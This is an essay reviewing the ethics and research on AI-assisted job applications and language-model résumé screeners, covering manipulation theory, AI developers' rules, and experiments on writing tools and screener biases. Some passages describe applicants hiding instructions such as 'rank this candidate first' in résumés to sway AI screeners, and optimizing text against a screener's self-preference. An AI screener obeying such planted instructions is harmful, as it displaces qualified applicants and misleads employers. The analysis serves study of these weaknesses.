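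The applicant can reply that any wording will push a reader one way or another. Defenders of "nudges", which are subtle influences meant to improve people's choices, make a similar argument. A surgeon, for example, has to quote either a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, and patients respond differently to the two. Noggle answers with a story about Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. The passengers can't help bumping into each other, so Jones takes the opportunity to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The shove isn't justified just because some bumping is inevitable, and the inevitability of framing likewise doesn't justify choosing words because they trigger a bias.

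A résumé tool could write fifty versions, score each with a copy of a screener and keep the winner, without anyone knowing why it won. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article discusses a similar algorithm, which tests variations of a website and keeps those that change users' behavior. Several philosophers think manipulation requires an intention, but Michael Klenk requires only that the manipulator disregards whether the method shows the target any reasons. On Klenk's account, an applicant who clicks "optimize" and submits the result unread may well be manipulating the employer. An applicant who reads the winning version and could defend each line in an interview has a better case that they aren't.

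Hidden keywords that name an applicant's real skills do surprisingly well on these tests. They are true and relevant, and they don't earn her credit for skills she lacks. The problem is that they are hidden, because a reader who can't see them can't ask about them. The same list would pass every test in a visible skills section, so an applicant with real skills has little need to hide it.

Some of the people who hide instructions in their applications will be the best candidates, so a manager who hires someone because of a hidden line may, by luck, hire the right person. Massimo Renzo's account still counts this as manipulation, which on his view includes getting people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason.

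The tests apply to one application at a time, so they miss much of the harm in mass sending. Three hundred accurate letters may each be faultless. If the letters each name a different hospital as the applicant's first choice, however, at least 299 of them are false. The checking test captures some of the harm, because a manager with thirty seconds per application can't check much. Marcia Baron's account of manipulativeness comes closest to covering the rest. She describes it as a vice of excess, which concerns how much people try to influence others as well as how they do it.

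These cases involve at least two different wrongs. Inventing experience deceives an evaluator who could still discover the lie. A hidden instruction disables the evaluator's judgment, because the verdict no longer depends on the applicant's qualifications and the evaluator has no practical way to notice. Wording aimed at a blind spot does the same to a lesser degree. The best sign that a method disables judgment is therefore that it fails both the checking test and the swap test. Disabling judgment isn't always worse than deception, since a lie about a nursing license could kill a patient, while a favored phrase might move a score by one point.

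The line also shifts with what evaluators expect. A machine-written letter does not deceive an employer who assumes that every applicant uses an assistant.

### What AI developers' rules say

Developers have written rules that bear on how an assistant should respond when an applicant asks for this kind of help. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It holds Claude to a higher standard of honesty than most people hold themselves. Claude should not tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing gift.

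Claude's honesty rules cover only sincere assertions, which are claims that Claude makes in its own name. A persuasive essay written at a user's request is a "performative assertion", which both Claude and the user know is not a direct expression of Claude's views. An enthusiastic cover letter written in the voice of a lukewarm applicant seems to fit this description too. But the employer who reads it is not part of that understanding, so something other than the honesty rules has to account for the employer's interests.

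Askell and colleagues treat whether Claude should help a user deceive somebody else as a question of avoiding harm, on which Claude's honesty principles have no bearing. Under the harm rules, they don't want Claude to produce deceptive essays or other artifacts, or to help people who are trying to deceive. They ask Claude to weigh how likely and how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, whether they consented, and how much difference Claude's help makes. Harm that a user does with Claude's help generally counts as less serious than harm Claude does directly. They compare the two cases to a locksmith who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar and one who breaks into a house.

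If an applicant asks for help inventing a hospital job, most of these factors weigh against helping. The request has no purpose except to deceive, the employer has not consented, and patients could suffer. The applicant could type the same lie unaided, which weighs in favor of helping. Leaving a brief, unhappy job off a résumé is a much milder case, and a sensible assistant would probably help. Askell and colleagues also insist that refusing is never automatically safe, and they suggest choosing a response by considering everyone who might plausibly send the same message. Treating every request for a stronger résumé as attempted fraud would mostly insult honest people.

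They also say that Claude acts for its "principals", such as the user, but should still care about other people's interests. When it negotiates for someone, for example, it should be honest and considerate toward the other party without representing that party's interests. In hiring, this would let Claude argue the analyst's case as well as the facts allow and leave the employer to ask about her weaknesses, but it would not let Claude help her trick the employer.

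OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the *Model Spec* (2025) the company's formal framework for model behavior. The October 27, 2025 version puts OpenAI's fixed rules first, then instructions from developers who build on its models, then instructions from users. OpenAI aims to give users as much freedom as is safe and feasible, but one of its red lines is that it will not allow anyone to use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Whether one applicant's hidden instruction counts as targeted manipulation is open to interpretation. A service that planted such instructions in thousands of résumés would fit the wording more easily. This red line is a promise about what the company will permit, whereas Anthropic's list of factors is guidance for the model's own judgment.

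The two companies' rules agree more closely when the model is the one screening applications. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions inside a document as information, not commands. OpenAI gives quoted text and tool outputs no authority by default. A screener that followed either rule wouldn't obey "rank this candidate first" in a résumé, but might consider the instruction's presence when judging the résumé.

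This protection, however, depends partly on how carefully the employer, or its supplier, built the software. In OpenAI's scheme, plain text in a user's message carries the user's authority unless something marks it as quoted or untrusted. If the software pastes a résumé straight into that message, the applicant's hidden line can look like an order from the employer. Both companies also acknowledge that their models do not always behave as the rules intend.

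### The self-defense argument

Applicants can reply that employers already judge them with software they don't explain and advertise jobs they aren't trying to fill. On this view, applicants shouldn't have to follow rules of fair dealing that employers ignore.

Employers also fail the same tests. An advertisement for a job that nobody intends to fill gives applicants false information, and anyone who spent an evening applying would feel used if they learned the truth. Applicants automatically rejected by an opaque filter usually can't find out why, let alone correct a mistake.

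Moral philosophy gives the argument some support. Sunstein thinks that a homeowner is entitled to lie to an armed thief who asks where the money is. Greenspan observes that people have often recommended manipulation to women in societies where women could not pursue their goals openly. Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, suggests that prisoners' manipulation may be a quiet way to resist a system that has taken away their freedom. An unemployed applicant facing a large company's filter is also the weaker party.

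The comparison with the thief is weak, though, because the thief has no right to the money or to an honest answer. A hospital has a legitimate reason to ask whether an analyst can analyze data, even if it treats applicants badly in other ways. The comparison works better when an employer asks about something that is none of its business, such as whether an applicant plans to have children.

Much of the harm also falls on people who did nothing wrong. Self-defense may justify harming an attacker, but harming a bystander is much harder to justify. When a hidden instruction succeeds, it displaces another applicant from the shortlist who had to face the same filter.

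The two complaints also justify different responses. A hidden instruction helps an applicant only when the employer has a real job to fill, so fake postings can't excuse it. They do give applicants a fair reason to apply more widely and put less work into each application. Opaque filters give applicants a fair reason to describe their true experience in the advertisement's own words, which doesn't mislead the manager.

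Self-defense also has to be necessary. Noggle considers an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. If manipulation is always somewhat wrong, saving lives can outweigh that wrong, but the interrogator should still prefer an honest method if one would work. Most applicants have honest methods available, such as visible keywords or a message to the hiring manager. The self-defense argument is strongest when they don't, as with the posting that demanded five years' experience with a two-year-old technology. An applicant who entered "5" on that form and explained the discrepancy at the top of the cover letter would get past the filter without misleading anyone who read the application.

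## Experiments with human readers of AI-assisted applications

The economic models and the moral tests leave open whether evaluators actually choose worse when applicants have help. Economists have studied this by randomly giving some applicants writing help and comparing how readers respond to them and to the other applicants.

### Corrections to a résumé

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, run on an online marketplace where employers around the world hire freelancers. In June and July 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 480,948 people began registering there as jobseekers. For a random half, software checked the self-description that serves as a résumé on the site. It underlined mistakes and suggested changes to spelling, grammar, word choice and tone. It could not write paragraphs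 or answer questions, so applicants had to supply the content themselves.

About 41% of each group completed registration and got the site's approval. Of these, jobseekers with the software were 8% more likely than the others to find work in their first month. The paper's first version (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023; Wiles then published as van Inwegen) gives a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 13%. Among those who found work, the software group also earned 10% more per hour, apparently because employers were hiring a different mix of people. The software group hadn't sent more applications or asked for higher pay, so the gain presumably came from how employers read the résumés.

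Better writing could have helped applicants in two ways. Corrections may have made it easier to see what an applicant could do, which Wiles and colleagues call the clarity view. Or employers may have taken clean prose as a sign of ability, which is the signaling view, and the software gave less capable applicants the same clean prose. If the signaling view were right, employers should have been disappointed with some of the people they hired.

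There was no sign of this. When a job ended, employers privately rated the worker out of ten, and the ratings averaged 8.84 for the software group and 8.835 for the others. Employers also gave the two groups similar hours and rehired them about as often. Since the software group cost more per hour, a disappointed employer would have had an extra reason to rate them lower.

This evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. Of every 108 people who found work with the software, about 100 would have found it anyway, so the two averages mostly reflect similar workers. If employers had rated the other eight a full point lower, the group's average would have fallen by only about 0.07, to 8.76, which is still inside the reported confidence interval of 8.74 to 8.94. The first version reports an 80% chance of detecting additional hires who were 0.2 standard deviations worse, but the interval looks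 too wide for the chance to be that high.

The researchers have also softened their conclusion a little. In 2023 they offered a model in which better writing does not signal ability, but in the abstract published in *Management Science* they call writing "an imperfect signal of ability". They also disclose there that Wiles and Horton received funding from the marketplace.

### Rewriting a whole pitch

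In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) tested a more powerful kind of help and measured the evaluator's accuracy directly. In 2023 they recruited 343 writers and 801 readers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A candidate who had worked in data science, for example, wrote one pitch for a data science job and another for a job in consulting, where they had no experience. The candidate could then rewrite both with ChatGPT. Readers with hiring experience in the field each judged eight pitches, estimating how likely the writer was to have done the job before. They knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT. Entrepreneurs and investors did a parallel exercise with business ideas in retail and education.

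ChatGPT raised readers' ratings of the pitches by 4% to 6% and made the ratings more alike. But readers evidently discounted the polish, because they estimated on average that 45% of the writers had experience, with or without ChatGPT. The true figure was about 50%. Readers were also willing to pay about $39 for a background check or a market study when a pitch had involved ChatGPT, versus $37 otherwise.

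Cowgill and colleagues report that screening errors rose by 4% to 9%, depending on the measure, but the main effect of ChatGPT was to make readers less sure. The 4% is a rise in readers' uncertainty. The 9% comes from the logarithm of the squared error, which magnifies differences among small errors. The plain squared error rose from 0.30 to 0.31, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Readers judged 22% of the pitches confidently and correctly without ChatGPT, and 19% with it. The share they judged confidently but wrongly also fell, from 17% to 16%.

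The readers weren't good at the task even without ChatGPT, so there was little accuracy for it to reduce. Always answering 50% would have given a squared error of 0.25, which is lower than the readers' error in either condition.

The average also hides opposite effects in two groups of writers. In Cowgill's model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of the writer's effort, expertise, boost from AI and luck. As in Frankel and Kartik's formula, an equal boost for everyone does no harm. If AI lifts a novice's pitch from 3 to 4 and an expert's from 4 to 4.2, the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.2. If it lifts the novice to 3.1 and the expert to 4.6, the gap grows to 1.5 and the reader learns more. The effect therefore depends on the covariance between expertise and the boost, meaning how much the two rise together.

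For writers from English-speaking countries, the covariance was negative, so ChatGPT helped novices more, and readers' errors (on the logarithmic measure) rose by about 17%. For writers from other countries, the covariance was positive, and errors fell by a similar amount. Cowgill and colleagues had suspected this might happen. An education entrepreneur with limited English still knows the names of the products and can tell when ChatGPT has written nonsense, whereas a newcomer with limited English has neither advantage. However, the readers' uncertainty did not clearly differ between the two groups of writers, so the reversal needs confirmation.

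The experiment was also harsher than most hiring, because half the pitches came from people asked to pose as experts in a field they had never worked in. Real applicants usually have at least some relevant background. The ChatGPT version was always a second draft, so some of the improvement may have come from the second attempt itself.

### Cover letters for four employers

*Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, was accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics* in February 2026 and reports two experiments on cover letters that came closer to ordinary recruitment. For the first, in spring 2024, the researchers recruited 137 students at two Dutch universities who were about to graduate and looking for work. Philips, PwC, Rabobank and VodafoneZiggo each supplied a description of an entry-level job and two recruiters. The students had an hour to write a letter to the firm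 they preferred. A randomly chosen group got ChatGPT 3.5 and a short lesson in using it, while the others got a lesson on LinkedIn and could not open ChatGPT. The three best letters won cash prizes, and recruiters could ask to meet strong candidates.

The recruiters, who did not know about the two groups, graded the ChatGPT letters 0.22 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average letter ahead of about 9% of the others, but a difference this large would arise by chance roughly 6% of the time. Weaker letters gained most, with an increase of 0.32 standard deviations at the 10th percentile of quality. For the opening paragraph, the increase was 0.43 at the 10th percentile and 0.08 at the 90th.

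Yet the recruiters were not clearly more likely to say they would interview the writer. Abbas Nejad and colleagues attribute this to which parts of the letters improved. Openings and closings got better, but the recruiters' interest in a candidate depended mainly on the motivation section and the letter's clarity. Nearly three-quarters of the students whose chats the researchers analyzed had asked ChatGPT for help with the content of their motivation section, without much success. ChatGPT cut language errors by more than a third, but it also used longer words, and a standard measure of reading ease fell by 12%. The recruiters noticed no overall change in clarity.

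This explanation is plausible, but the sample is too small to establish it. The estimated improvement in the motivation section was 0.15 standard deviations, not far below the 0.25 for the opening. The result for interviews is even less precise. The point estimate is that ChatGPT raised the odds of a more favorable answer by 28%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about a quarter to more than a doubling. This experiment could not detect an effect as small as the 8% that Wiles and colleagues found.

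### Recruiters who know, guess or have no idea

For their second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues paid 401 recruiters in Britain and elsewhere in Europe to grade five letters each. The letters came from a set of twelve from the first experiment, six written with ChatGPT and six without. Each group of six had two weak, two middling and two strong letters. The researchers told some recruiters nothing about ChatGPT. They told others that some of the letters were written with it and asked them to guess which. They told the rest exactly which letters were written with it.

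The recruiters guessed correctly 49% of the time, no better than chance, and confident recruiters did no better than hesitant ones. An employer who rejects letters because they "sound like AI" may therefore be rejecting people more or less at random, at least when applicants have worked on the text themselves, as these students had.

Recruiters who knew which letters involved ChatGPT graded strong letters written without it about 0.25 standard deviations higher than recruiters who had to guess, and were more interested in interviewing the writers. They did not mark down the letters that involved ChatGPT. Abbas Nejad and colleagues conclude that recruiters reward applicants who manage without AI but do not punish those who use it. In other research, such as a laboratory experiment that Wiles and colleagues cite, disclosure has led to penalties.

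But the recruiters who had heard nothing about ChatGPT graded the same strong human letters only 0.09 standard deviations lower than the fully informed recruiters did. The outlier was the group that had to guess who had used ChatGPT, which graded these letters lower than both other groups. Much of the apparent reward may therefore come from removing a suspicion that had counted against good writers. If so, the applicant with the most to lose is someone who writes an excellent letter without AI and sends it to a recruiter who knows that AI is common but can't tell who has used it. However, the set contained only two strong letters written without ChatGPT, so something particular to those two could have affected the result.

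### Asking strangers for a referral

In *Building AI Agents to Improve Job Referral Requests to Strangers*, Chu and Huang (2025) studied referral requests, which often come before an application. On Blind, an online forum used mainly by technology workers, jobseekers ask strangers to recommend them to an employer, and 54% of these requests attract no offers of a referral. Chu and Huang had a language model rewrite such requests. A second model, trained on earlier requests and their replies, predicted whether each version would attract an offer, and no human read the rewrites. Given one successful and one failed request, this second model would pick the successful one about 68% of the time.

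Simple rewriting raised the predicted chance of an offer from 39.2% to 42.6% for the weaker half of the requests but lowered it from 60.7% to 57.2% for the stronger half. When the rewriting model was also given successful requests from similar people, the weaker half's chance rose to 44.7%, a relative gain of 14%, and the stronger half's was unchanged.

The apparent pattern that AI helps weak writers most may be partly an artifact. Chu and Huang sorted the requests by predicted success, and the predictions are imperfect, so some requests were in the top half only because they contained phrases that the model scored too highly. Almost any rewriting would remove some of those phrases and pull the scores back toward the average. Consistent with this, simple rewriting left the overall average unchanged at 49.9%. The version with examples raised it to 52.7%, but the same prediction model had helped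 choose the examples. Chu and Huang acknowledge that this may exploit the model's quirks, and they describe their tools as prototypes to test before an experiment on real users.

### Why the results differ

The three sets of experiments with human readers differ in more than the software.

| | Wiles and colleagues | Cowgill and colleagues | Abbas Nejad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | Corrections to the applicant's own words | Rewriting with ChatGPT | Drafting and rewriting with ChatGPT |
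| Text | Résumé of about 70 words | Pitch for a job or a business | Letter of about 430 words |
| What readers knew | Nothing about the help | Which pitches involved ChatGPT | Nothing at first; varied in the second experiment |
| What researchers measured | Hiring, pay and satisfaction | Judgment of the writer's experience | Grades and stated interest in an interview |

A tool that corrects errors can make a résumé clearer without making a novice sound like an expert, because applicants still have to supply the facts. ChatGPT can give someone the vocabulary of a profession they have never practiced. This difference is probably the main reason Wiles and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion than Cowgill and colleagues did.

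The results also depended on the applicants. Only about a fifth of the people in the marketplace came from the United States, Canada, Britain or Australia, and résumés written without the software had an error rate of 8% of words. The Dutch students, who had all taken a degree in English, had an error rate of 2.8%. They had less to gain from corrections, and the longer words offset some of the gain.

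Readers also had different expectations. In 2021 an employer had little reason to suspect that software had improved a freelancer's self-description. By 2024 recruiters believed that 61% of applicants used language models, and those in Cowgill's experiment knew which pitches had involved one. Readers who know this can avoid overrating the whole group, and Cowgill's recruiters did avoid it, but the knowledge doesn't help them identify which polished pitches came from experts.

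The studies measured different outcomes. Cowgill and colleagues measured whether readers could tell who had done a job before, not whether that person would do it well. Wiles and colleagues observed what employers thought after the work was finished, but had no independent measure of ability. Clearer résumés could leave employers as satisfied as before even while ChatGPT makes it harder to tell when an applicant is bluffing.

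### What treating some applicants cannot show

An experiment that helps only some applicants in an otherwise unchanged market measures their advantage over the rest, not what would happen if everyone had the same help. Suppose that 100 people in each half of the marketplace experiment would have found work without the software. If employers then hired four more people from the software group in place of four from the other group, the software group would have done 8% better (104 hires against 96), but the total number hired would still be 200.

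Wiles and colleagues say they cannot measure this displacement. They expect it to be small, and perhaps welcome, because newcomers compete with established freelancers who already have an advantage. If established freelancers lost the jobs, the comparison between newcomers would still be accurate, but it would not include those freelancers' losses.

Employers can also keep trusting good writing during a small experiment and lose that trust later, when more applicants use an assistant. In the earlier example of a cover letter that takes effort to write well, 30 of 100 applicants were strong and only they wrote good letters. If an assistant lets 5 of the 70 weak applicants write one too, 30 of the 35 good letters, or 86%, still come from strong applicants. An employer who keeps trusting good letters will rarely regret it. If all 70 write good letters with the assistant, the share falls to 30%.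 Employers' satisfaction when few weak applicants have the assistant is therefore little evidence of how well their trust would serve them when all do.

Random assignment also removes applicants' choice of whether to use AI. Outside the experiment, stronger applicants may use it more or less than weaker ones. Applicants who use AI may also apply for more jobs over time, although the freelancers in 2021 did not do so during their first month with a fairly modest tool.

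Abbas Nejad and colleagues use a model to extend their results beyond their sample. Based on the grades in their first experiment, they assume that AI shrinks the difference between any two letters to about 61% of its original size. They also assume that better employers want better workers. In the model, the loss from mismatched hires peaks at 0.8% of the total value of the matches, when about 80% of applicants use AI. The loss then falls to zero when everyone uses AI, because employers know that every letter has been improved in the same way and can work out the original ranking. This result depends on AI changing every letter by the same predictable rule. In Cowgill's model, by contrast, people gain different amounts from the same tool, and the reader can't see how much each person has gained.

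Testing these predictions requires a market in which many applicants get help at once. According to *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), Freelancer.com created one in April 2023 by introducing a tool that writes cover letters, and applicants then used it for 16.8% of the letters they sent.

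## Experiments with AI screeners reading visible text

Researchers have tested AI screeners much as economists tested human readers, by changing an application's content or wording and recording the effect on the verdict.

### How a model scores a résumé

An AI screener's request to its language model can be very simple. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of racial bias in fourteen models, asked for a single "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) asked for a score from 1 to 10, with 7 or 8 meaning a strong match.

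A model scores résumés using patterns it absorbed in training, not a formula someone wrote. If those patterns lead it to overrate a phrase, it will tend to do so in every résumé. When Pagan and colleagues had models score the same documents four times, the scores typically varied by half a point or less. A recruiter who judges a letter unfairly probably won't read it again at another employer, but an applicant can meet a model's error at every employer that uses the model in a similar way. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which every company uses one system with the same criteria and an applicant gets interviews everywhere or nowhere.

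Employers that use different AI models can still reject many of the same applicants. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models from five companies rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and compared a quarter of the ratings with human ones. The models tended to err in the same direction, and the more accurate models had the most similar errors. They then simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers' choices were unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of that agreement is legitimate, since good judges should agree about weak applicants.

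The same difficulty affects the best evidence from real hiring. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4 million applications screened by one vendor, pymetrics, whose models scored how applicants played online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than chance would produce. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent equally appealing applications from invented applicants to 108 large American firms. Rejections followed chance closely, but the employers had no differences in quality to agree about.

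Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against condemning shared algorithms through a quick analogy to single-crop farms. A shared screener might be more accurate than the recruiters it replaces. But sharing a screener makes its blind spots more useful to applicants, because wording that works on one employer's screener may work on hundreds.

### Noticing what is missing

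A screener should at least prefer the better-qualified of two applicants. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* by building résumés from real job descriptions and adding or removing qualifications. When two résumés differed by one qualification, nine models picked the better one between 44% and 93% of the time. When they differed by three, the best models reached 99%. Most of the errors were refusals to choose, which do little harm if a person then looks at both résumés. But many employers' systems don't allow the model to abstain.

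Roy and colleagues adapted this method for their November 2026 audit, *Can AI Judge You?* They took 14 job descriptions from India, in fields from software to surgery, and had a language model write a résumé for each that met every requirement but included no extra qualifications. The résumé for a backend software engineer, for example, documented work with SQL databases and automated testing. They then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones, which gave 210 résumés in all.

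Experts in the relevant fields compared the originals with versions containing a single edit, and 79.6% of their 186 judgments went the expected way. The task was easy because the form highlighted the edits, so the remaining fifth suggests that some edits hardly mattered to people who know the jobs. A screener that ignored those edits was not clearly wrong.

Four models then judged each résumé 20 times. The table shows the percentage of jobs for which the average verdict fell, as it should have, after required qualifications were removed.

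| Model | Pass/fail, one removed | Pass/fail, three removed | Score out of 100, one removed | Score out of 100, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 7% | 36% | 86% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 86% | 79% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0% | 14% | 79% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 79% | 100% | 100% |

The measure favors the scores, which look far better on it than the pass/fail verdicts. It counts any fall in the average, and a score that drifted at random would fall about half the time. A pass/fail verdict changes only in borderline cases.

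The errors in pass/fail verdicts are still serious because these applicants no longer met the stated requirements. MiniMax-M3 gave the backend engineer's original résumé 72 points and the version with three required qualifications removed 59.5, but it recommended both in every trial. Adding one preferred qualification raised the score in 57% to 93% of jobs but rarely changed the pass/fail verdict. These unchanged verdicts were not errors, because the original résumé already deserved to pass.

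When Roy and colleagues asked about each qualification separately, the models reliably detected additions but were much less reliable at detecting missing requirements. MiniMax-M3 detected 26% of the missing requirements and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 87%. In comparisons of two résumés, all four models picked the stronger one more often when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first.

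The models also used the scale differently. The cutoff that best matched a model's own pass/fail verdicts was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a manager who switched models without changing the cutoff would get a very different shortlist.

### Same qualifications, different words

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, kept the qualifications of 102 invented candidates fixed and changed only the presentation. They made résumés wordier, turned bullet points into paragraphs, polished the prose with AI, or imitated file-conversion damage. Even when both candidates in a pair got the same treatment, six small open models changed their verdict 28% to 46% of the time. Some of these changes only broke or created a tie. But the most accurate model, which ranked the stronger candidate higher in 78% of pairs,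 still changed its verdict in 30% of comparisons.

If wording matters this much, a screener might favor wording it would have produced itself. Xu, Li and Jiang tested this in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), using 2,245 résumés that people wrote before AI assistants were common. Nine models each wrote a new version of each résumé's opening summary, based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one, seeing only the two summaries.

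Xu and colleagues measure self-preference as the share of choices that go to a model's own text minus the share that go to the alternative. Eight of the nine models favored their own text, by up to 98 percentage points. The smallest model showed no preference. After adjustment for length, tone and other features of the writing, the gap was still 67 to 82 points for the larger models. GPT-4o's gap of 82 points is equivalent to choosing its own summary about 91 times in 100. People also judged some of the pairs for three of the larger models, and those models consistently chose their own summaries even where the people preferred the human one.

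In the main experiment, the competing summaries did not always contain the same facts. In a published example, the human summary mentions a friendly attitude and a talent for network problems, while GPT-4o's mentions a degree, a second language and several past jobs. A screener given only the summaries had a good reason to prefer the fuller one, so Xu and colleagues ran another version in which the models could only reword the human summary. The preference weakened, but for some models the gap still exceeded 90 points.

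The name "self-preference" is also slightly misleading, because the effect was weak and mixed when screeners compared their own text with text from other models. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. The screeners mostly favored machine-written prose in general, so an applicant could get much of the benefit by using a leading assistant, without knowing which model the employer used.

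To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. In each pool, five candidates competed for four places, and each candidate appeared twice, once with a human-written summary and once with a summary written by the screener. Depending on the occupation, the versions with the screener's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gains in fields such as sales and accounting. If those percentages are the ratio between the two versions' chances, the screener's versions took roughly 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places, instead of the two they would get with equal chances. Real pools don't contain the same person twice, and wording would matter less if the candidates differed more.

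### A smaller effect in full applications

Pagan and colleagues ran a larger test on newer models. Eleven models wrote 5,500 cover letters for people with real résumés, and nine of the models scored them on a ten-point scale. When the screeners saw only the letter, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the highest-scoring writer, raised candidates' scores 0.45 points above their average across all writers. When the screeners also saw the résumé, the largest advantage for any writer was 0.12 points. The strongest self-preference was 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially none. By comparison, when the screeners saw only résumés, well-suited candidates scored 2.25 points more than moderately suited ones.

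The question format probably explains much of the contrast with Xu's results. A model that must choose between two accounts of one person can pick the one it rates higher nearly every time, even if the ratings would differ by only a tenth of a point. Pagan and colleagues also included no human-written letters, so their results do not contradict Xu's finding that human prose loses to machine prose.

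In the worst case Pagan and colleagues found, 25 stronger candidates all used letters from Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, and 25 weaker ones used letters from DeepSeek V3.2. Because of the mismatch, 1.8 of the stronger candidates lost their places. About two lost their places even when everyone used the same model. The researchers worry that applicants who can't pay for better models will suffer most. Few applicants are likely to depend on a laptop model, though, because commercial chatbots have free versions.

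Measurable features of the text explained nearly all the differences between writers. Screeners most rewarded resemblance to the job advertisement, and they also favored letters that were easier to read. GPT-4o-mini's letters were closest to the advertisement and ranked second when screeners saw only letters, but they fell slightly below average once screeners also saw the résumé. An applicant who tested tools on letters alone could easily pick the wrong one.

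### Matching the writing tool to the screener

Suppose the hospital screens résumés with the same model that powers the data analyst's usual assistant. If she doesn't know this and has the assistant tidy her résumé, she benefits from the screener's blind spot by luck. Her edit is ordinary presentation as long as the résumé is true.

Knowing about the preference does not by itself make her conduct wrong. Suppose she has read that screeners mark down human prose, and she asks the assistant to reword her summary to avoid the penalty. She has told the manager nothing false, and the manager can read every word. The self-defense argument is stronger here than for hidden instructions, because she is correcting an error that would otherwise count against her.

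The case is different if she finds out which model the hospital uses, has it write and score fifty summaries, and submits the highest-scoring one even though she thinks her own draft describes her better. Under the tests for exploitation, she is targeting a blind spot in the model, because the method would work as well for a less qualified applicant.

A good way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the applicant would send the same version to a careful human reader. She would if the rewrite is clearer and closer to what the job requires. Where people preferred the human summary but the model ranked its own higher, an applicant who knew this and chose the model's version would be exploiting the model's error. Her intention affects how much she is to blame, but not whether another applicant loses a place to her.

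### The employer's duty to repair

Some would say the employer is at fault, since the employer chose the screener and can test it. Castleman and colleagues argue that organizations using general-purpose models for hiring need to test them on their own jobs, because it is unclear whether AI companies offer any guarantee of validity that outsiders can verify. An employer who removes the bias also protects every applicant at once, whereas an applicant who refuses to use the favored tool may lose to one who uses it.

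Self-preference can be reduced, but the fix may make a screener worse at judging candidates. Xu and colleagues told the screeners to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text, which cut GPT-4o's self-preference from 82 to 61 points and Llama-3.3-70B's from 79 to 30. Letting two much smaller models vote alongside the main one cut the figures to 30 and 23. But replacing the small models with coin tosses would also have halved the bias, while making the panel worse at everything else. One of those small models ranked the stronger candidate higher in only 55% of Chen and Xiao's pairs. An employer who uses these fixes should therefore check that the screener still recognizes qualifications.

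Pagan and colleagues found that showing the model the full application doesn't always make it less sensitive to who wrote the letter. Adding the résumé moved Gemini 3.5 Flash from the most sensitive screener to the least, but made DeepSeek V3.2 more sensitive.

Small employers can seldom do this testing themselves. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out that few decision-makers have the resources to build their own systems, so much of the responsibility has to fall on vendors. Courts may push vendors to accept it. In June 2026, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. An applicant rejected because of the chatbot she used would have a harder case, since discrimination law does not protect people for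 their choice of writing tool.

The employer's duty does not excuse the applicant who tested fifty summaries, because other applicants still bear part of the cost.

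## Hiring records from Freelancer.com before and after AI writing tools

Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs, recorded nearly every click before and after it introduced its AI writing tool in April 2023. Two teams of economists have used these records. One team, Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert, began work in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out. According to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, they had already noticed by then that specific, detailed applications tended to win the job.

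### A market for small coding jobs

An employer on Freelancer.com describes a task, such as building a web page, and gives a price range. Workers bid a price and write a short proposal that serves as a cover letter. The site ranks applicants mostly by their past work and ratings there, without using their prices or proposals. The employer can message a few applicants before hiring one or none.

Galdin and Silbert studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 fixed-price coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024. The average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT's release and 63 afterward. Employers' clicks suggest that they considered about 12 applications per job before the release and 17 afterward.

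To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five concerned the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal, and four concerned more general qualities, such as clear English and relevant experience. The job-specific questions counted double, but they scored zero if the worker had sent nearly identical text to another employer. Total scores ran from 0 to 18. When people scored some of the same proposals, the model's scores differed from theirs no more than their scores differed from each other.

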